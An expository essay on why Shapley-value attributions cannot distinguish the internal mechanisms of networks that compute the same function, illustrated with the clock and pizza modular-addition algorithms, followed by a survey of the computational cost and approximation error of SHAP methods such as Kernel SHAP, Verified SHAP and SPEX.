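The neuroscientist David Marr proposed analyzing information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents the problem and which steps it takes. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery that carries out those steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. For a network, the implementation level consists of multiplications by the weights and the hardware that performs them. Anyone who has the weights already knows essentially all of this, but we usually don't know the algorithm.

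Shapley values summarize the function from inputs to outputs, which belongs to the computational level. Networks that compute the same function can still differ at the algorithmic and implementational levels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviorally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are also close to the network's actual activations. Shapley values don't predict intermediate values, so we can't test them for explanatory faithfulness.

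### Two ways to add modulo 59

To add modulo 59, we add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. For example, 30 + 40 = 70, which leaves 11. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this. Each network receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 58 and produces a logit for each of the 59 possible answers. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one algorithm that such networks seemed to learn, now known as the clock:

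1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, so its coordinates are (cos wa, sin wa). With k = 1, the numbers go around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock face.
2. Add the two angles. The network can do this by multiplying coordinates, since cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and a similar identity gives the sine. Going past a full turn takes care of the remainder.
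3. Compare the result with the position of each possible answer c. The logit is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

The second step has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b. Attention makes this possible, because it multiplies information from the tokens by weights that also depend on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues wanted to know what a network would do if its attention weights were fixed. They found another algorithm, which they called the pizza:

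1. Place each number on a circle, as before.
2. Take the midpoint between the two points. It lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)). All pairs with the same sum modulo 59 have midpoints on the same line through the center.
3. Double the angle. The midpoint's direction gives only half the angle we need, and the midpoint can be on either side of the center. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The result is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).
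4. Compare this with each possible answer. The logit is approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The lines in the second step cut the disc into slices, which is how the pizza algorithm got its name. The algorithm needs only absolute values, not the product of a and b. Ordinary units compute absolute values easily. One unit outputs the positive part of a number, another outputs the positive part of its negative, and the two add up to the absolute value.

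Computing a sum from the midpoint of two points on a circle fails when the points are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints are at the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two of 59 evenly spaced points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close, and the logits for those pairs are too small to be reliable. The network gets around this by using several circles with different values of k, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another.

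Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart with several tests. Here are three results for a network with fixed attention and one with ordinary attention, both of which get every sum right:

| Test | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the network's internal representations of a and b. The two responses must be the same if the network uses only the midpoint of the representations, whereas if it multiplies them, the response to a change in a depends on b. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm, because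 its logits contain a factor that depends on a − b.

The last test reduced the representations of the numbers to a few circles. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got no sums right at certain values of a − b. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

Of these tests, distance irrelevance is the only one that needs nothing but outputs. The others measure or edit the representations inside the network.

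Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention strengths between the two extremes. As the strength increased, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and some seemed to use both. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the paper does not establish how those networks add.

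### What scores the two algorithms get

Suppose we want to explain why a network gives the right answer for a pair (a, b). Let v be the probability that it gives that answer when we draw any missing number at random from 0 to 58. With neither number present, v is 1/59. With only a present, every sum is still equally likely, so v remains 1/59. With both present, v is 1.

Whichever number is revealed first contributes nothing, and the second contributes 58/59. Averaging over the two orders gives each number 29/59. This holds for every pair and for every network that adds correctly, whether it uses the clock algorithm, the pizza algorithm or a memorized table of all 3,481 sums. The scores correctly show that both numbers are needed and count equally.

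Logits contain more information. Let v now be the logit of the correct answer, and take idealized versions of the two algorithms with a single circle and k = 1. For the clock, v is 0 unless both numbers are present, because a cosine averages to zero over the full circle. With both present it is 1, so each number scores 1/2. For the pizza, v is 0 with neither number present, about 0.21 × cos(w(a − b)) with either one alone, and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| with both. Here are the results for two pairs:

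| | Clock, any pair | Pizza, 10 and 10 | Pizza, 10 and 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v with neither number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v with one number | 0 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| v with both | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Score of each number | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

At (10, 10), the two algorithms get identical scores even though their logits are different functions, and only the interaction distinguishes them. At (10, 40), their scores are far apart because 10 and 40 are nearly opposite on the circle.

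This doesn't contradict the argument, because the two idealized networks don't compute the same logits. The Shapley values also add very little here. The two numbers always get equal scores, so each score is half the logit, and we could have seen the same difference by reading the logits directly.

A network's logits can also depend on a − b without the network taking midpoints. We can build a network with one hidden unit for each of the 3,481 pairs. Each unit receives a 1 if its first number is present and a 1 if its second number is present, subtracts 1 from the sum, and replaces negative results with zero, so it is active only for its own pair. If we set each unit's 59 outgoing weights to the logits that a pizza network gives for that pair, the new network reproduces the pizza network's logits exactly. It uses no circles or midpoints, but its scores match the pizza network's for any background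 drawn from the numbers 0 to 58. The same construction can copy a clock network.

### When outputs are only nearly the same

Separately trained networks almost never agree exactly, but when their outputs are very close, their Shapley values are too, so testing more inputs may not reveal which mechanism each network uses. Suppose the outputs of two networks differ by at most ε on every input that the removal rule uses. Each v(S) is one of these outputs or an average of them, so it also differs by at most ε between the networks. A Shapley value is an average of differences between two values of v, so it differs by at most 2ε.

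Larger differences can show up in the scores, including some that ordinary test data would miss. Two networks that agree on all normal cases may disagree on the unusual input combinations that interventional removal creates. Finding such a disagreement would show that the networks compute different functions. To infer a mechanism from this, we would also need to know which outputs each candidate mechanism predicts, and those outputs would have to be hard for any other mechanism to produce.

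Networks trained on modular addition show how a model's outputs can suggest the wrong algorithm. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention, the design associated with the pizza algorithm. In the network they examined most closely, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%, so the outputs alone would suggest that it uses the clock algorithm.

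Yip and colleagues found the reason by examining the MLP. Each of its units responds mainly to one frequency, meaning one value of k, but most also respond weakly to twice that frequency. The main response produces pizza logits. The weak one adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)), which helps the correct answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza logits are weakest. If this second term had half the strength of the first, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) would vary between 0.5 and 0.75 rather than between 0 and 1. The corrected logits then look much more like a clock's. When they isolated the part of the MLP's contribution that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% of it and the clock formula 85%.

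In other systems, the outputs give no evidence of which mechanism produced them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares a network of four noisy parity units that feed back into each other with a chain in which signals travel only forward. If we read the outputs after the systems' response delay, both respond to inputs with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of input tests can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reaches those odds after about four. But if one unit goes unrecorded, some pairs of different mechanisms produce identical data.

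### Should an explanation ignore the wiring?

Some researchers regard this insensitivity to mechanism as a strength. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) require attribution methods to always give functionally equivalent networks identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, a definition that does not involve how the network is built. Training may also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on little more than the random starting point. It would be odd if a loan applicant's income received a higher score under one set of weights than under another.

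This is a good argument about attribution. An applicant who wants to know what counted against her doesn't need to know how two networks differ if they would treat every applicant alike. But the requirement also guarantees that the scores can't distinguish between networks that compute the same function in different ways, and the paper's conclusion acknowledges that it has not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

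The same team, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, had set out the idea a year earlier in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). They considered examining a network as one would a program written by a person, but thought this would be hard. Instead, they gradually brightened an image from black and measured how the output responded to each pixel along the way. The network responded mostly to strong, distinctive patterns at low brightness and to subtler ones at higher brightness. They speculated that the network makes an initial prediction from distinctive patterns and then refines it.

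The measurements can't support this inference. They show an order of brightness, but every image, dark or bright, goes through all the layers in a single forward pass. A network that computed the same function but processed subtle patterns in its earliest layers would give exactly the same measurements.

A difference in mechanism that doesn't affect the outputs can start to affect them once someone changes the network. The two networks in Zhong and colleagues' comparison add equally well, but when their representations are cut down to three circles, one loses almost 9% of its correct answers and the other loses none. Anyone who wants to edit, compress or retrain a network needs to know about such differences. Knowing the mechanism may also help us predict outputs on untested inputs, which matters when there are far too many inputs to test.

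### Methods that pass through the layers

Some attribution methods do use the network's internal structure. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation start from the output and pass shares of it back, layer by layer, until they reach the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example of two small networks that these methods score differently although the networks are functionally equivalent. Writing R(z) for a unit that returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the two networks are

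f(x1, x2) = R( R(x1) − 1 − R(x2) )

g(x1, x2) = R( R(x1 − 1) − R(x2) )

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first unit. They give the same output for every input, because the order makes no difference when x1 is at least 1, and both networks return 0 when x1 is less than 1.

We explain the output at (3, 1) with (0, 0) as the baseline. Both networks return 1 at (3, 1), 2 at (3, 0), and 0 at (0, 1) and (0, 0). Changing x1 from 0 to 3 therefore raises the output by 2 if x1 is changed first and by 1 if it is changed second. Changing x2 from 0 to 1 has no effect if x2 is changed first and lowers the output by 1 if it is changed second.

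| | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values of x1 and x2 | 3/2, −1/2 | 3/2, −1/2 |
| DeepLIFT scores of x1 and x2 | 3/2, −1/2 | 2, −1 |

In its basic form, DeepLIFT compares how much each unit's input and output change between the baseline and the case being explained. In f, the last unit's input rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1, so the method halves each contribution that passes through that unit. The contribution from x1 changes from 3 to 3/2, and the contribution from x2 changes from −1 to −1/2. In g, the last unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the method leaves the contributions unchanged there. The first unit has already reduced the contribution from x1 from 3 to 2, and the contribution from x2 remains −1.

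The invariance argument therefore doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, but the result is still one number per input. Someone who didn't already know both networks could not work out from the scores 2 and −1 that g subtracts 1 before its first unit. The scores depend on a trivial difference in wiring without describing it, which makes them less useful for finding out which inputs mattered and not much help for understanding the mechanism.

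The example also matters for SHAP, because Deep SHAP, the fast approximation for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee proposed, builds on DeepLIFT. Since f and g have equal Shapley values, if an approximation of this kind gives them different scores, at least one set of scores is wrong, and the difference is an error rather than information about the mechanism.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single, more general algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. Suppose an answer between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows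 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem this way exactly, but McCracken and colleagues propose that it does so approximately. The units for each frequency favor a group of answers close together on that frequency's circle. Each group contains many wrong answers, but the groups for different frequencies overlap mainly at the correct one. They prove that, under a simplified model of the network, the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the correct answer from the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Trained networks fit this pattern well. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the activity of individual units with simple sine waves and found that the networks stayed accurate under a wide range of training conditions.

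On this account, the clock and the pizza still differ in their details. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of points still to visit in different ways.

In a second paper from an overlapping team, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the first-layer MLP units by frequency and plotted the totals the units receive for every pair of numbers. A true clock should have produced a circle at this stage, but both networks produced the filled disc expected of a pizza network, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. After a statistical comparison of hundreds of trained networks, the paper concludes that the pure clock doesn't arise naturally in practice.

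The discs are strong evidence against a pure clock, but I don't think they show that the two designs work in the same way. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed the older tests. In their table, they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity between the fixed-attention and ordinary-attention networks as "very strong", although neither test separates the two designs in every case. They also report that some units in the ordinary-attention networks respond partly to a + b directly, as if attention were doing a little of the multiplication that the clock requires.

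The invariance argument doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because it requires only two networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. The table of 3,481 units and the circle are different mechanisms on any reasonable view. The dispute also illustrates the argument, because a score of 29/59 for each number is compatible with either side's conclusion. Both sides relied instead on activations, weights and gradients inside the networks.

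This raises the question of how finely we should distinguish mechanisms. If we count every difference in the weights, then swapping two hidden units along with all their connections creates a new mechanism, which seems absurd. If we count only differences in the function, then functionally equivalent networks have the same mechanism by definition, so there is no difference in mechanism for the scores to miss. The useful descriptions lie in between, and there can be several for the same network. Yip and colleagues, for example, describe the pizza algorithm at a lower level. They found that the MLP doubles the angle roughly as one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles, with each unit supplying one rectangle.

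Which description we need depends on what we want to predict. We can use the account based on remainders to estimate how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus. To predict which sums a network will get wrong after we remove all but one of its circles, we need to know whether and why its logits shrink when the two numbers are nearly opposite on the remaining circle.

Researchers have begun to compare networks' mechanisms more precisely. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines two models as interpretively equivalent if they share a mechanistic interpretation, and offers a way to estimate this without first interpreting either model. A single network can also fit more than one interpretation, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found for networks trained on simple Boolean functions, so examining a network's internals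 doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

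## How cost and approximation error grow with the length of the input

A network that adds two numbers has two inputs, so v has only four values, and computing exact Shapley values takes a moment. A prompt to a language model can have thousands of tokens, and each one doubles the number of coalitions. Suppose a program could evaluate a million of them per second:

| Inputs | Coalitions | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
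| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 36,500 years |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | out of reach |

Interventional removal multiplies the number of model runs by the number of background cases. With 100 background cases, explaining one output of a model with 20 inputs takes about 100 million runs.

### Models with a shortcut

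These figures assume that we go through the coalitions one by one, but some models don't require this. In a linear model with interventional removal, an input adds its weight times the difference between its value and its average, whichever coalition it joins. Computing the Shapley values of a thousand inputs therefore takes a thousand multiplications.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, when inputs are independent, computing the Shapley values is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output, so a shortcut for one gives a shortcut for the other. One direction follows from the efficiency property, which says that the scores add up to the output minus the average output. Anyone who has the output and all the scores can therefore work out the average.

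The other direction relies on the fact that the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size. It is therefore enough to know the total of v over all coalitions of each size. To find these totals, let each input be present with probability q, and otherwise draw its value from the background. For the AND model at (1,1), each input is then 1 with probability (1 + q)/2, so the average output is

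(1 + q)²/4 = 1/4 × (1 − q)² + 1 × q(1 − q) + 1 × q²

The three coefficients on the right are the totals we want: 1/4 for the empty coalition, 1 for the two single inputs together, and 1 for the pair. If we couldn't do the algebra, we could find them by computing the average output for three values of q and solving three equations. To get one input's score, we do this twice for the remaining inputs, once with that input fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. With n inputs, we compute about 2n averages instead of evaluating 2ⁿ coalitions.

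This helps only if the averages are easy to compute. For a model that returns 0 or 1, with every combination of inputs equally likely, the average output is the share of combinations for which the model returns 1. Finding it exactly means counting those combinations. Counting problems of this kind belong to a class called #P (pronounced "number P" or "sharp P"). The better-known class NP contains problems of deciding whether at least one solution exists, and counting the solutions is at least as hard. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody has found a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

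Van den Broeck and colleagues found that computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, but this no longer holds once the sum passes through the curve. The computation is also #P-hard for neural networks made of such units.

Marzouk and colleagues extended the comparison to the other removal rules. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

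| Model | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees | fast | fast | fast if inputs are independent, hard with real data |
| Trees that classify by vote | hard | hard | hard |
| Neural networks | hard | hard | hard |

When a model sums the outputs of many trees, additivity lets us compute Shapley values for each tree separately and add them. This doesn't work when the trees vote and the model outputs only the winning class. Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks even with a single baseline, where each v(S) takes one run of the model, so the difficulty doesn't come from averaging over background data.

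*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that exact scores can be computed in polynomial time for networks whose weights and activations can only be +1 or −1, if the number of units per layer is fixed. Fixing the number of layers instead doesn't make the problem easier. Current language models are very wide and don't restrict their weights to these two values.

All these hardness results concern exact answers and the worst cases in a class of models. A particular network may still be easy to explain, and an approximation may be good enough.

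### Guaranteed limits instead of enumeration

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, look for groups of coalitions that can be handled together. Take a small network that returns R(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1), where R again replaces negative numbers with zero. All three inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). The first input adds nothing to the empty coalition and 1 to every other coalition. A simplified version of the method finds its score as follows:

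1. Put all four coalitions of the other inputs in one group. The first input adds between 0 and 1 to each, so its score is between 0 and 1.
2. Split the group according to whether x2 is present. The coalitions with x2 have half the total weight in the Shapley formula, and the first input always adds 1 to them. The score is therefore between 1/2 and 1.
3. Split the coalitions without x2 according to whether x3 is present. The coalition of x3 alone has weight 1/6 and gains 1. The empty coalition has weight 1/3 and gains 0. The score is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

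The method never has to separate the coalition {x2} from {x2, x3}. In a larger network, one group may contain billions of coalitions.

The program uses bound propagation, a technique from neural network verification, to find the limits for a group without checking each member. If a unit computes x1 − 2x2 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −2 and 1. If the unit then replaces negative results with zero, its output lies between 0 and 1. The program carries these ranges through the layers to the output. The ranges always contain the true values but may be too wide, and splitting the group into smaller groups narrows them. A user who stops the program early still has guaranteed limits for every score.

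Boetius and colleagues tested Verified SHAP on small networks trained on standard tables, with 100 background cases and a ten-minute time limit. The enumeration program in the SHAP library was faster for up to 2^20 coalitions but ran out of memory beyond that. Verified SHAP computed exact scores for up to 2^25 coalitions, which took a median of 316 seconds. On breast cancer data, with 30 inputs, it bounded every score to within 1% of the network's output but didn't reach exact values. On sonar data, with 60 inputs, it bounded them to within 10% in 13 seconds but did not reach 1%. It failed to find tight bounds on the hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news datasets, though all three have fewer than 60 inputs.

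The result for 60 inputs covers 2^60 coalitions, but its margin of 10% in either direction may be too wide to show whether a score is positive, since each input would get less than 2% of the output if all 60 shared it equally. The method did find exact scores for an image divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds. It never had to split large groups of coalitions because the program established that v was constant over them. The running time depends on the network and the case as well as the number of inputs, and so far the method has been used on networks far smaller than a language model.

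### Estimating scores from samples

For longer inputs, people estimate Shapley values. The simplest method draws random orderings of the inputs, adds the inputs one at a time in each order, and averages how much each one changes the output. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses this method to decide which pieces of a long context a language model needs, gives the number of evaluations as roughly M × n for M orderings of n pieces. For 100 orderings of a 1,000-token prompt, this is about 100,000 forward passes. If each took a tenth of a second, one explanation would take almost three hours.

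The typical error of such an average is the spread of the individual contributions divided by the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. In the AND model, an input adds either 1/4 or 1/2 depending on the order. The spread is 1/8, so averaging over 100 orders gives a typical error of about 0.01 on a score of 0.375.

Sampling error can be much harder to reduce for long prompts. Suppose a language model's answer depends on one sentence of ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt, and v is 1 if all ten are present and 0 otherwise. Each of the ten then scores 0.1, and the other 990 score zero. In any one order, the last of the ten to be added gets all the credit. Over 100 random orders, each of the ten will be last about ten times, give or take three, so tokens with identical scores may easily get estimates of 0.07 and 0.13. Reducing the typical error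 from 0.03 to 0.01 takes nine times as many orders, or 900,000 forward passes.

Each forward pass also takes longer as the prompt grows. Each token attends to all earlier tokens, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length, as *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) notes. The rest of the network's computation grows in proportion to the length. Doubling the prompt therefore doubles the number of passes per order and makes each pass take two to four times as much computation, for a total of four to eight times as much.

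That paper reduces computation by changing only the end of the prompt and reusing the intermediate results for the unchanged beginning. This doesn't help much when every token is a player, because a random coalition usually leaves out one of the first few tokens. Even removing each token once, without using coalitions, takes 1,000 extra passes for a 1,000-token prompt. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) describes that as already too much computation for a system that has to answer users in real time.

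### Kernel SHAP's regression

Kernel SHAP makes better use of each model run. Instead of following orders of arrival, it samples coalitions and fits a formula that gives each input one number:

v(S) ≈ φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the inputs i in S

The fit minimizes the squared errors, with each coalition weighted by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the formula must match v exactly for both. This is how the method enforces efficiency.

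We can check this on the AND model. Matching the empty coalition makes φ₀ equal to 1/4, and matching the full one makes φ₁ + φ₂ equal to 3/4. Each single input has a v of 1/2, so the formula would fit both if φ₁ and φ₂ were 1/4, but then they would add up to 1/2 instead of 3/4. The best fit with the required sum raises both equally, to 3/8, which is the Shapley value.

Kernel SHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values when it covers all coalitions, but in practice it covers only a sample. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), for example, uses it to measure how 100 adjectives affect language models, which gives 2^100 possible coalitions. With 100 adjectives, the 100 single-member coalitions have a total weight of 1, while all the 50-member coalitions together have a weight of 0.04, so Kernel SHAP mostly fits inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

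Each sampled coalition helps estimate all the scores at once, but the error still falls only with the square root of the sample size until the sample covers a substantial share of the coalitions. A single run also doesn't show how large the error is. To find out, Boetius and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 100 times with the largest samples that fit in memory. On a mushroom dataset, the 100 runs took 346 seconds, while Verified SHAP computed the exact scores in 25 seconds.

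FastSHAP, the method of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, trains a network to predict Shapley values. Most of the computation happens during training, so each new explanation can be computed quickly. The predictions are still approximations, with no guaranteed margin of error for any particular input.

### When two runs disagree

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant, Alice, whom a model turns down with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the most important inputs. A second run, with the same model and application, ranks three different inputs highest: her savings, checking account and credit history.

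One study ran SHAP five times per case on four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 inputs, drawing a new background of 100 cases each time. Rankings often changed between runs, including the top-ranked input, even for confident predictions. The order could change even when two sets of scores were close overall, which matters because people usually read the scores as a ranking. One set of 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per explanation, and checking it with five runs took five times as long.

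Much of this variation probably came from changes in the background, which changed v, rather than from sampling coalitions. Three of the four tables had eight or ten inputs, few enough for Kernel SHAP to cover every coalition within its limit of 1,024. Each run on those tables may therefore have computed nearly exact Shapley values for its own v. In Alice's case, there were 16 inputs and 65,536 coalitions, so both the background and the sampling may have contributed.

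A larger background would make the scores from different runs more alike, but it would take more computation. Replacing the background with a few typical cases also made them more alike, but Hwang and colleagues found that the resulting scores could differ sharply from those for the full training data. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that the scores are right.

Sampling error would probably matter much more for long prompts than it did in these tables, because 1,024 coalitions would be a tiny sample of the possible ones for 1,000 tokens. The background, however, often wouldn't vary between runs, because programs often replace a removed token with a fixed symbol.

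### Searching for a few large interactions

The methods discussed so far treat v as if it could be any function. If a language model's output depends on only a few combinations of tokens, a program can search for those instead. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this by writing v as

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over every set of inputs T.

The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. Like Möbius coefficients, they contain all the information in v, but small errors in the model's outputs affect them less. For the AND model, F is 9/16 for the empty set, −3/16 for each single input and 1/16 for the pair. An input's Shapley value is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over all sets T of odd size that contain the input. For AND, this gives −2 × (−3/16) = 3/8, as before.

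SPEX assumes that v is sparse, meaning that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a planned set of masked inputs. The plan makes it possible to combine the outputs into 768 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large one.
2. Run the model again with shifted versions of the masks. A shift changes the sign of some coefficients, depending on which inputs they involve, so the pattern of signs reveals which inputs belong to the large coefficient. An error-correcting code, of a kind developed for sending messages over noisy channels, allows for some wrong signs.
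3. Subtract the coefficients found so far from all the sums. This may leave only one large coefficient in sums that had several, so repeat the search until nothing more turns up.

The number of model calls SPEX makes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In the main experiments, it made 21,504 calls for 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. Trying all 4,096 coalitions of 12 inputs would take fewer calls than SPEX, but from 15 inputs upward SPEX needs fewer.

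Kang and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predict the model's output when a random half or so of the input is masked. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that they are no better than always guessing the average. For a small language model that judges whether film reviews are positive, the results were:

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
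| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SHAP's very poor figures don't show that the Shapley values were wrong. Kang and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since Shapley values are meant to add up to the output for the complete input, and the axioms don't ensure that they predict outputs for other inputs well.

Even exact scores can predict the output on masked inputs poorly, as the ten-token sentence shows. Each token's exact score is 0.1, so when each token has a one-half chance of being masked, the scores predict an output of about 0.5 on average. The actual output is almost always 0, because all ten tokens remain in only 1 of 1,024 cases. The R² of these exact scores is about −280. Errors in estimating more than a thousand scores may also have worsened the figures in the table, but the table doesn't separate these errors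 from the poor fit of exact scores.

Comparing SPEX with LIME is more informative, because LIME fits its one number per word to masked inputs. The difference between LIME's 0.59 and SPEX's 0.71 on the longest reviews roughly indicates how much the interactions add. SPEX still misses a good deal at that length, and its R² was 0.55 on questions about passages of 512 to 1,023 words. The method can fail altogether if v is not sparse.

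Tens of thousands of calls are still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large joint effect, then pairs of them usually do too. In two tasks, dropping one member from a set with one of the largest coefficients gave another such set more than 80% of the time.

ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees without calling the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit. On film reviews and image captions, the method matched SPEX with about a tenth as many model calls.

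The inputs in those two tasks had at most 512 parts, and the saving may shrink for longer ones. For an input with n parts, Butler and colleagues budgeted between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) calls, which grows faster than SPEX's logarithmic number of calls. For an input with 1,000 parts, their budget would be between about 20,000 and 80,000 calls, compared with SPEX's 43,008.

ProxySPEX also does worse when interactions are not hierarchical, as in three-way parity with (0, 0, 0) as the baseline. At (1, 1, 1), the only large coefficient apart from the average is the one for all three inputs together. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, and here no single input improves its predictions, so it has no basis for choosing its first split.

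*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with ProxySHAP. It also starts from trees, but then corrects the scores using the differences between the trees' predictions and the model's outputs. With enough samples, the estimates approach the true values even if the trees fit badly. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX with both small and large numbers of model calls, including in tests with thousands of inputs.

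### Shortcuts that change the question

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer players. *Shapley in Context* (2026) scores the risk section of company filings, which averages about 13.5 pages, by treating its headings as the players. A typical filing has five headings and therefore 32 coalitions, few enough for a language model to evaluate them all.

Grouping can also remove the sampling error. If the ten-token sentence is a single player, adding it raises v from 0 to 1 wherever it comes in the order, so one order gives its exact score of 1. But this score doesn't show which words in the sentence mattered.

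A group's score also need not equal the sum of its members' scores. Suppose v is 1 if three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise. Each token scores 1/3, so the first two total 2/3. If we join those two into one player, there are two players, both required, and each scores 1/2. Both results are exact, but for different sets of players, so it matters whether the chosen groups are natural units for the text and the task.

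Other shortcuts replace the value function v. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to find the tokens in a supplied document that support a word in a language model's answer. For each token in the document, the method stores the model's internal representation of the text just before it. When the model produces a word, the method looks up the stored representations most similar to the current one and lets the tokens that followed them vote, with closer matches counting more. The value function is 1 if the vote favors the word the model produced and 0 otherwise.

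Computing exact Shapley values for this kind of vote takes time that grows only with the square of the number of tokens, after some rounding of the weights. On two tests of finding the right evidence, the method was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier ones. But it removes tokens only from the vote, and never runs the language model on a prompt without them. A token can raise v only by voting for the word produced, so only copies of that word can have positive scores. If a document says that a country moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja and the model answers "Abuja", the word "moved" can't get a positive score, however much the answer depended on it.

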